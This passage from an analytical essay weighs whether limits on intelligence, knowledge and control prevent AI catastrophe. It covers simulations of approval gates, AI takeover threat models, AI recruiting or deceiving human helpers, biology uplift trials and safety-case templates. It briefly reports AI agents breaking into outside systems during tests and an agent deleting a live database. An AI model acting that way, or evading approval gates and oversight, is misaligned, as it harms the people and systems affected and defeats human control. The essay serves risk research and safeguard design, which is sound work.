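Chaos is therefore a good argument against a plot with hundreds of steps that must all go as expected, but a much weaker one against a simple plan or a planner that watches what happens and adjusts.

### Luuk's formula for competence

Luuk combines many of these arguments in a formal model. He scores intelligence $I$, knowledge $K$ and control $C$ from 0 to 1 for a given kind of goal, and writes

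$$\text{Competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

The terms stand for different ways of getting something done. An agent can discover something new and put it to use ($IKC$), follow a procedure others have worked out ($KC$), or use power it already has without understanding much ($C$). Control appears in every term, so an agent with no control achieves nothing.

Luuk supports the formula with historical examples. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements of light that prompted the theory. Conversely, rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an obedient state.

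An agent with intelligence $I = 0.4$, knowledge $K = 0.5$ and control $C = 0.2$ has a competence of $0.04 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.34$. Doubling its intelligence raises this to 0.38, doubling its knowledge raises it to 0.48, and doubling its control raises it to 0.68.

This ranking comes from how Luuk wrote the formula. A small increase in intelligence raises competence by $KC$ times that increase, and an equal increase in knowledge or control always raises it by at least as much. The formula assumes that intelligence matters least, so it cannot provide evidence for that claim. Luuk openly chose a simple expression that fitted his assumptions, and he describes it as an accounting device.

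A bigger problem is that the formula treats the three quantities as separate. Suppose that doubling the same agent's intelligence also makes it persuasive enough to double its control. Its competence then more than doubles, from 0.34 to 0.76. Luuk recognises that an AI might gain control by manipulating people, but he deals with this outside the formula.

He deals with it by listing what would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

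1. Somebody starts a superintelligent system.
2. The system already has the knowledge it needs, or quickly acquires it.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
4. It then has the competence to cause one.
5. It quickly uses that competence to do harm.

An AI could gain catastrophic power by getting past a weak barrier to dangerous equipment that already exists, by carrying out an attack entirely on computers, or by inventing something physical, such as a new weapon. Luuk mainly argues that physical invention would be slow because it requires experiments. Chemists can imagine around $10^{33}$ drug-like molecules, but it takes days or weeks to make one and years to test it on patients. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

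### How much faster a more intelligent agent can be

Luuk next asks how much time intelligence saves. An agent chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool in which a share $r$ are productive. With probability $b$, which represents its intelligence, it picks a productive one for certain. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability $r$. Its chance of success on each test is therefore $b + (1-b)r$. If two agents have intelligence $b_1$ and $b_2$, the first finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

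$$M = \frac{b_1 + (1-b_1)r}{b_2 + (1-b_2)r}$$

Let $b_1 = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 0.1$. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, $M = 0.91/0.19$, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If half are productive, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because the less intelligent agent often succeeds by luck. As $r$ approaches zero, luck stops helping and $M$ approaches $0.9/0.1 = 9$, which is its upper limit however hard the problem is.

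This ceiling offers limited reassurance because it depends on how people score on the same scale, which nobody has measured. A perfect chooser could be at most 10 times as fast as a human scientist who scores 0.1, but up to 1,000 times as fast as one who scores 0.001.

### Six simulated searches

Luuk tested the formula with computer simulations, each containing 100 real hypotheses. An agent could test some of these only after confirming others, much as a chemist has to make one compound before trying to turn it into the next. In most scenarios he added hypotheses that could never help. In two of them he also put gates on ten hypotheses that many others depended on. The gates represent safeguards such as a second person's approval, and they made a test take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

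He ran every scenario 100 times with agents at five levels of intelligence and measured how long each took to make all the progress it could. Times are in arbitrary units, and the table compares agents with intelligence of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Scenario | Time per test | Useless hypotheses per real one | Known at the start | Gates | Time at 0.1 | Time at 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
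| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 0 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 0 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Every speed-up stays below the ceiling of 9. The first two scenarios differ only in the number of useless hypotheses. Adding useless hypotheses increased the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 because the less intelligent agent wasted so much time, even though the more intelligent agent was also slightly slower than before. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover. If the remaining work is easy, intelligence saves little time, and if it is hard and physical, the experiments take a long time anyway.

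But someone worried about a catastrophe cares much more about how long an attack would take than how many times faster it would be than a human attempt. If the remaining work were easy, less intelligent agents could do it quickly too, which would be worse.

A perfect chooser, with intelligence of 1, took 9.4 units of time in the digital scenario and 902 in the physical one. Luuk had assumed that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, so the chooser needed about nine tests in both scenarios. The gap therefore mostly reflects his assumption, which is reasonable for drug trials but much less so for experiments that take a few minutes.

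The gates reduced the advantage of intelligence considerably. In the digital scenario, gates made the agent with intelligence of 0.9 take 4.9 times as long, and the agent with intelligence of 0.1 only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays are especially effective against superintelligent systems, which waste little time on anything else. But the more intelligent agent lost 41 units of time, while the less intelligent one lost about 56. If a unit is one second, the gates delayed the superintelligence by 41 seconds. A gate is useful only if it lasts long enough for somebody to notice the attack and respond, so requiring a person to approve an action the next morning would help far more than a 20-second delay.

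The simulations also fit awkwardly with Luuk's main recommendation, which is to restrict control and knowledge before intelligence. Lowering intelligence from 0.9 to 0.1 slowed the digital search from 10.5 units to 90.3, while adding gates slowed it only to 51.5. The difference was larger in the physical scenario. Luuk answers this objection with sensible reasons that do not come from the simulations. Limiting intelligence would be impractical, Luuk argues, because a system that was improving itself quickly would leave no time to do it, limited systems would be less useful, and another developer could build an unlimited one.

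### What the model leaves out

Raising intelligence from 0.9 to 1 made the simulated agents only 2 to 12 per cent faster. Luuk infers that further intelligence would achieve little. But he defined an intelligence of 1 as always picking the hypothesis with the best immediate payoff, so no agent could do better. The agents could not invent a hypothesis missing from the list or design a better kind of test.

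Better tests could greatly reduce the number an agent needs. A DNA sequencer can read millions of fragments in one run, where earlier biologists read a few at a time. If a single experiment could confirm three of the hypotheses an agent needed, a perfect chooser would need three tests instead of nine. Luuk replies that more informative tests would reduce the number only by a constant factor, and that people would also need time to develop and check any new method. But he accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and he calls the assumption that each test takes a fixed amount of time his model's strongest commitment.

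His agents also test one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a project requires ten discoveries in a row, with ten candidates for each and one day per test. A researcher who tries the candidates in random order takes 5.5 days on average to make each discovery, or 55 days altogether. One who always picks the right candidate first takes ten days. But the first researcher would also take ten days if she had ten laboratories, because she could test all ten candidates at once. Nobody can finish sooner as long as each discovery depends on the one before.

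Luuk makes this last point himself, and adds that running many laboratories requires money and permission, which are forms of control. This reply is fair for an AI that has escaped and has no money, but less convincing for one that works for a large company or a government, which may already own the laboratories.

Simulation is another way to avoid slow tests. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Working out the shape of one in a laboratory used to take months or years. However, AlphaFold learned from more than a hundred thousand structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and they still check the predictions that matter most. If computers could settle eight of the nine tests in Luuk's physical scenario at digital speed, a perfect chooser would need about 108 units of time instead of 902, nearly all of it for the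 one remaining slow test.

An attacker may not need every test either. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design, because its physicists were confident enough in their calculations and smaller experiments. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and works reliably, but an attacker can accept a substantial chance of failure.

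The physical limits therefore seem real, but they apply mainly to an AI that needs to discover something new about the physical world. Luuk agrees that if existing knowledge is enough for a catastrophe, control is the only remaining obstacle in his model.

### Digital attacks

Digital attacks escape most of these limits. A program can try thousands of ways into a network within minutes, and it can often practise on a copy of the target. Luuk accepts that digital attacks are the main exception to his argument. He says that machine-speed bank transfers and sudden changes to cloud computing systems, for example, might be over before anyone could respond.

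He recommends "physics in the loop", meaning that somebody has to do something physical before a dangerous digital action can go ahead. Two people might each have to turn a key, or an engineer might have to confirm a command on a separate device. At PocketOS, such a requirement would have given someone a chance to ask why the agent was about to delete the live database.

But to kill millions of people, a cyberattack would probably have to do lasting physical damage or start a war. Ransomware has closed hospitals and pipelines, but engineers have usually got them working again within days or weeks. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence that a failure can spread establishes much less than evidence that nobody could recover from it.

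Digital and physical systems are also less separate than they sound. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that AI has no body by pointing out that a system can affect the physical world through software, organisations and human operators. For example, a power station's software controls a physical turbine.

### Acting through people

Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI without a body could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They suggest preparing for this the way companies already train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. This would help against a clumsy attempt, but they do not show that it would work against a system much more persuasive than any human fraudster.

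Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) gives a better reason to doubt that an AI could easily control people. Elkus borrows the idea of friction, the many small things that go wrong in war, from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. Vladimir Putin expected much less resistance to his 2022 invasion of Ukraine than he met, because he depended on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to trick the software that manages them into raising prices. An AI that relied on human helpers would also have to cope with people who lied to it, took its money and did nothing, or misunderstood their instructions.

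Elkus says that this does not decisively refute stories about an AI takeover. He cites Toby Ord's point that hackers and scammers steal large sums and blackmail people entirely over the internet. They face a lot of friction, but they can approach a very large number of people and need only a few to comply.

An AI that needs human helpers risks being reported by anyone it asks. If it asked strangers for help with something obviously dangerous, and each had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing and a 2 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, its chance of finding a helper before someone raised the alarm would be one in three. If the plan needed three helpers, the chance of finding all of them first would be 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. If the AI were persuasive enough to reverse the two percentages, that chance would rise to 8 in 27, or about 30 per cent. Greater skill at persuasion would therefore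 make a large difference, but a plan that needed many willing accomplices would still probably fail, as the RISE plot did in Chicago.

An AI could reduce this risk by hiding its purpose. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel or a programmer who fixes one small part of a program has little reason to report anything. Luuk proposes dividing authority so that no single deceived person can approve a dangerous action, and making people confirm each other's identity through a separate channel. These safeguards work best where an institution has something specific to guard, such as a missile or a bank's payment system, and do less to protect ordinary services that anyone can buy.

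People already give AI systems control when it saves them time or money, so an AI may not have to manipulate anyone to get it. Luuk admits that companies have commercial reasons to let agents do more and remove approvals that slow them down. AI agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as they did when they broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026.

Some people go further and argue that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk agrees that if this were true, restricting an AI's control would eventually fail, and people would have to rely on the AI having acceptable goals. But he does not think the claim follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would still have to find the flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded.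 Whether it could do all this would depend on how people had built the particular system.

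## Whether AI lets unskilled people do what only experts could

An AI system may find it hard to get money and a way to act in the physical world, but people can already act physically, and some have plenty of money. The narrowing claim, applied to people, is that technology keeps reducing the ability someone needs to cause a catastrophe. The best-known version is a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes him as saying that the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by one point every year and a half. The joke plays on Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep doubling.

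If the minimum IQ literally fell at a steady rate, the number of people above it would grow faster and faster. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 1 person in 32,000 scores above 160 and about 1 in 2,300 above 150. If the minimum were 160 today, it would reach 150 in 15 years, and almost 14 times as many people would be above it.

Nobody has measured any such minimum. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a forum post, takes the idea seriously but admits that it is vague. Its author asks whether the size and pace of the drop are constant and what they depend on, and guesses mostly economic growth. A reader of Schneier on Security (2015) objected that IQ matters less than resourcefulness. He thought he could find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb with only a weak grasp of the physics, but he had no way of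 getting the materials. His example separates knowledge and control from intelligence, and the joke makes more sense as a claim about all three. Technology helps a slow thinker more by letting him use an answer that somebody else has already found than by making a hard problem easy.

### Sotos's formula

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, extends the idea in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) to argue that people worry about the wrong kind of software. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks the danger from any intelligence depends on what it is connected to. He points out that Stalin was not superintelligent but controlled the Soviet security police, and could not have killed a million people in two years from Switzerland.

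Sotos uses "savant" for a computer system that greatly outperforms humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts protein shapes. He argues that a malicious person with the right savant software could already do most of what people fear from a superintelligence. Biotechnology worries him most because so many people practise it, whereas he counts only two people who could start a global nuclear war.

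He supports this with a formula. Let $N$ people be able to end civilisation, and let each of them have the same probability $P$ of doing it in any given year, independently of the others. Civilisation survives $y$ years with probability $(1-P)^{Ny}$. Setting this equal to one half and solving for $y$ gives

$$\text{Median lifespan of civilisation} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N\ln(1-P)}$$

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median lifespan is 231 years. With 30,000 it is 23 years. When $P$ is small, the formula is very close to $0.69/(NP)$, where $N$ is the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and $P$ is each person's yearly chance of doing so, which includes their willingness. Doubling either number halves the lifespan. The earlier calculation of capable attackers instead multiplied the number of willing people by the share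 who were able.

Sotos treats a superintelligence as one more member of the group. If it is no more dangerous than a biologist, adding it to the 3,000 shortens the median lifespan by 28 days, and adding it to the 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. He then considers a far more murderous AI with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it is equivalent to about 50,000 extra biologists. He plays this down because he expects so many capable humans to appear sooner. But the formula gives a much less relaxed answer for the group sizes in his own examples:

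| People able to end civilisation | Median lifespan without the AI | Median lifespan with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

The claim that superintelligence adds little therefore holds only if $N$ is already very large. The same applies to a human being in another of Sotos's examples. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifespan would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance per year, the median would be 4.2 years.

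Sotos thinks $N$ may be very large. The figure of 180,000 is his count of people who wrote at least five scientific articles classed under genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He admits this is only a rough proxy for the ability to make a civilisation-ending plague. The count is probably far too high, since a scientist can publish on wheat genetics for decades without learning to make anything dangerous.

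If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving the 11 years from 2015 to 2026. Sotos considers one in a million "probably too low", but with two in a million the chance would have been about 2 per cent. Someone who in 2015 thought Sotos's figures and a risk of 1 per cent a year equally likely should by 2026 give Sotos's figures a probability of only about 13 per cent, because civilisation had about a 90 per cent chance of surviving under the lower risk. This suggests that fewer people are capable of ending civilisation or that they are less likely to try and succeed.

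Nobody could run this test if everyone had died, so some philosophers think survivors should give little weight to their own survival as evidence. That objection does not apply to smaller disasters, which leave plenty of people to record them. Anyone who could engineer a plague that ended civilisation could presumably also engineer a lesser one, but there is no publicly known case of anyone releasing an engineered virus to kill people.

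Sotos's argument is still useful as a warning about growth in the number of capable people. If new software multiplied that number by ten and $P$ stayed the same, the median lifespan would fall to a tenth of what it was. So far, the most impressive work with specialised biology software has come from experts. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can help beginners do the same.

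### What the written tests show

Researchers call the difference that AI makes uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to do harm with an AI model beyond what ordinary tools already allow, and measure it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

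A ratio of 1 means the AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody could do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious warning. They also recommend testing the AI alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether people are working with the model or just copying its answers.

The first alarming results came from tests of AI models working alone. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about problems that arise in virus laboratories. Expert virologists who were given questions chosen to suit their own specialities got 22 per cent right on average, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, got 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

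A beginner may not be able to get a correct answer from a model that is capable of giving it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore compared beginners working with and without AI. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one condition. The participants took eight sets of tests on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

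Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues could also compare them with experts who had the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is biased towards the novices if they took longer. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were ignoring good answers or asking for help badly. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

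These results badly weaken one version of the limit claim. If beginners had been unable to cause a catastrophe only because they lacked experts' knowledge, a chatbot subscription would have removed much of the obstacle by 2025. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, however, had textbooks and degrees but lacked skills that can be learned only by practice.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also supply practical skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The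 models' safety filters were switched off.

The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial, but the researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began.

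That measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The results for parts of the work were more favourable to AI. Among people with AI, 69 per cent completed the cell-growing task, against 55 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, describes this as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

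Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been a moderate hindrance, but the model gave an 86 per cent probability that it helped at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered beforehand.

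Most specialists had expected AI to help much more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the outcome from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median guess was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists guessed 30 and 40 per cent, and were less accurate than either of the other groups.

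In the group without AI, five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with little more than search engines and videos. More than half of the group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Some of the practical skills that are supposed to keep beginners out seem easier to learn without AI than people thought.

### Bad advice and clumsy hands

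Hong's and Zhang's participants used models of about the same generation, so progress in AI cannot explain why one group gained little and the other gained a lot. The kind of work seems to matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for analysis on a computer than for laboratory work.

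One possible reason is that text is a poor way to teach practical skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep them free of contamination. During the trial, people using AI came to think it was less useful, while those not allowed to use it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

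Another reason is that the advice was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the participants' conversations with the mid-2025 models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including about which materials to choose. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert would have recognised many of these mistakes, but one of them could set a beginner back a week.

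Better models will help only a little if beginners fail because they are clumsy and have never seen the work done, but should help a good deal if beginners fail because the model misleads them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. But a successful experiment takes more than accurate advice, and nobody has yet published a randomised laboratory trial of beginners using the 2026 models.

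In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio publication, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on beginners' inexperience, and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their evidence is about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That deserves respect, but experts are often bad at remembering what it was like not to know something, and the virologists who overestimated the novices in the trial also had long experience.

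People who lack practical skill might also have machines do the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and then run the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its materials and repaired it, and its creators did not test whether beginners could use it for anything dangerous. A beginner using such a laboratory would depend on access to somebody else's equipment instead of on skill, which gives the owner a chance to check what the beginner is doing.

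### How much a null result proves

The laboratory trial found no clear effect, which scientists call a null result. This is evidence against some fears, but it is easy to conclude too much from it.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

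Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers who want to claim an AI model is safe must decide beforehand how large an effect would be dangerous, then show that the real effect is smaller. In their view, finding no significant difference is not enough. The trial provides some reassurance by this standard, because the interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, below the fivefold uplift they give as an example of an effect that would matter for safety.

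A long project could still turn small advantages into a large one. If a project has five steps, and AI independently makes success at each 1.42 times as likely, the whole project becomes almost six times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this over the three core tasks, for which their model estimated a combined effect of only 1.32. The tasks were probably not independent, since someone who is patient and careful at one tends to be so at the next.

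The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to buy materials, hide from the police or put the separate tasks together. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum Shinrikyo worked for years, and they were paid by the hour and could not study at home. Four in ten of those with AI never showed the model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might learn to use it better, although the participants who used AI most did not succeed more often at growing cells.

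The models tested are also out of date. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He suggests running one about every six months to check how far the quicker written tests can be trusted.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters changed their minds only a little after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Asked to suppose that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they raised their estimate for an outbreak to 0.7 per cent.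 A fivefold difference in beginners' success rate thus raised the estimate to only about double the original 0.3 per cent, which makes sense if motive, opportunity and accidents also matter.

### People who already have some training

Testing whether AI helps trained people may matter more than testing whether it helps beginners. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 willing attackers, the expected number capable of an attack was 0.5 among the 50 trained people and 0.095 among the 950 untrained people. If AI made the untrained people five times as likely to be capable, the expected total would rise from about 0.6 to about 0.98. If it instead made the trained people twice as likely to be capable, the total would rise to about 1.1.

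Evidence about trained people is scarce. The METR article explains that trials with them are much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. In one of Anthropic's written tests, run in 2026 for its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates drew up plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. The ratio of about 1.7 is far below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices, but experts start from a much higher level.

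The few known cases of suspicious use also involve people with training. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Chinese-language report from Singapore in October 2026, states that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which users broke its rules by doing work that could support biological weapons. In some, users asked for help with research that could make human viruses more infectious. The company said that all the users were researchers outside the United States and that it had closed their accounts. They may have meant no harm. One scientist quoted in the report points out that malicious and ordinary research often use very similar methods, which also makes it hard for a company to block one without the other.

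### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain danger thresholds, which are mostly defined by uplift. A model reaches OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help they would not have had without the model. It reaches Anthropic's if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies also have a higher threshold for models that could help experts or governments. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the companies test for these abilities in incompatible ways, so nobody can properly compare the results.

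In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and better security against theft. It had found that people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that such tests had involved as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring these protections, but had not established that it had. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

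Hong's participants worked in the laboratory that same summer, using Claude Opus 4 among other models, and AI did not significantly help them complete the core tasks. The companies may still have been right. They had asked whether they could rule out a serious danger, and a trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds could not have ruled it out. The METR article recommends preparing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to build. The filters' main drawback is that they sometimes block requests from honest scientists.

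According to Hindustan Times, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The companies' money could make the lab less independent, but they also have the models its scientists need to test.

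### Open-weight models

A developer can filter questions only if people use the model through its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and people with modest technical skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A threshold may therefore give protection only until an open-weight model catches up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader measure of ability, it put the average lag at about three months. On either estimate, by the autumn of 2026 people could download models about as capable as those Hong's participants used. The trial's organisers had switched off the safety filters, so their result is a reasonable first guess at how much such a model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

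However, these estimates are about general ability, and an open-weight model may be further behind in biology. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with fairly small models, and found that the gaps in the models' knowledge were hard to fill by retraining. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. OpenAI did the opposite that year, retraining its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. It still did worse than o3, and only slightly better than existing open-weight models.

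Mistakes about open-weight models are also harder to correct. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the filters the same day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after their participants first entered the laboratory. If open-weight models are only three months behind closed ones, people could be running the equivalent of a new closed model at home well before a trial that long showed whether it was dangerous.

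## How fast AI systems are gaining dangerous abilities of their own

Filters can stop a model from helping a would-be attacker, but they do much less against an AI agent that causes harm by itself during an ordinary task. Until recently, the main reason to think such agents were safe was that they were not capable enough to do anything terrible. This is the limit claim applied to machines, and developers have relied on it so heavily that researchers have written it out as a formal argument for releasing a model.

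### The inability argument

Engineers in dangerous industries write documents called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

Nuclear power station operators have to show that a dangerous machine will stay under control. AI developers have had the easier option of showing that their machine isn't dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case of this kind, in which a model is acceptable because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

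*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out in detail how to argue that a model is incapable of cyberattacks. The model must be unable to do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed. A developer who cannot show this has to argue that the safeguards will hold, or that the model will behave well even if it could get past them. Inability is the simplest case to make because nobody has to know the model's goals.

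The template works like this:

1. The developer lists ways in which the model could lead to serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. The developer examines at least the easiest of these attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't manage them can't manage harder ones.
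3. It replaces the attack with test tasks that are safe to run and simple to mark. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters.
4. It finds out how people with different levels of skill do on the tasks, and sets a limit. In the example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
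5. It tests the model, alone or with people, and shows that the results stay below the limit.

Each step needs its own evidence. The test tasks must resemble real attacks closely enough that failing them is evidence the model couldn't carry out a real one, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to choose tasks the model fails. The limit depends on experiments with human volunteers, who may be less determined than criminals. Testers must also try to get the model's best performance, using good prompts, software tools and extra training. Even then, a government might do better by training it on a secret collection of software flaws. Tests can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for new ones after release and be ready to withdraw the model, though Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong commercial reasons not to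 withdraw it.

They also suggest attaching a probability to each claim, because the template treats claims as either true or false. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, there is about a 53 per cent chance that all six are. If one claim were false, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

An inability argument also depends on the latest test results. Repeated failures show only that nobody has made the model succeed yet, and a single success refutes the argument. Each new model needs a new argument, and an old model may need one too after someone builds better tools for it.

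### Models that recognise tests

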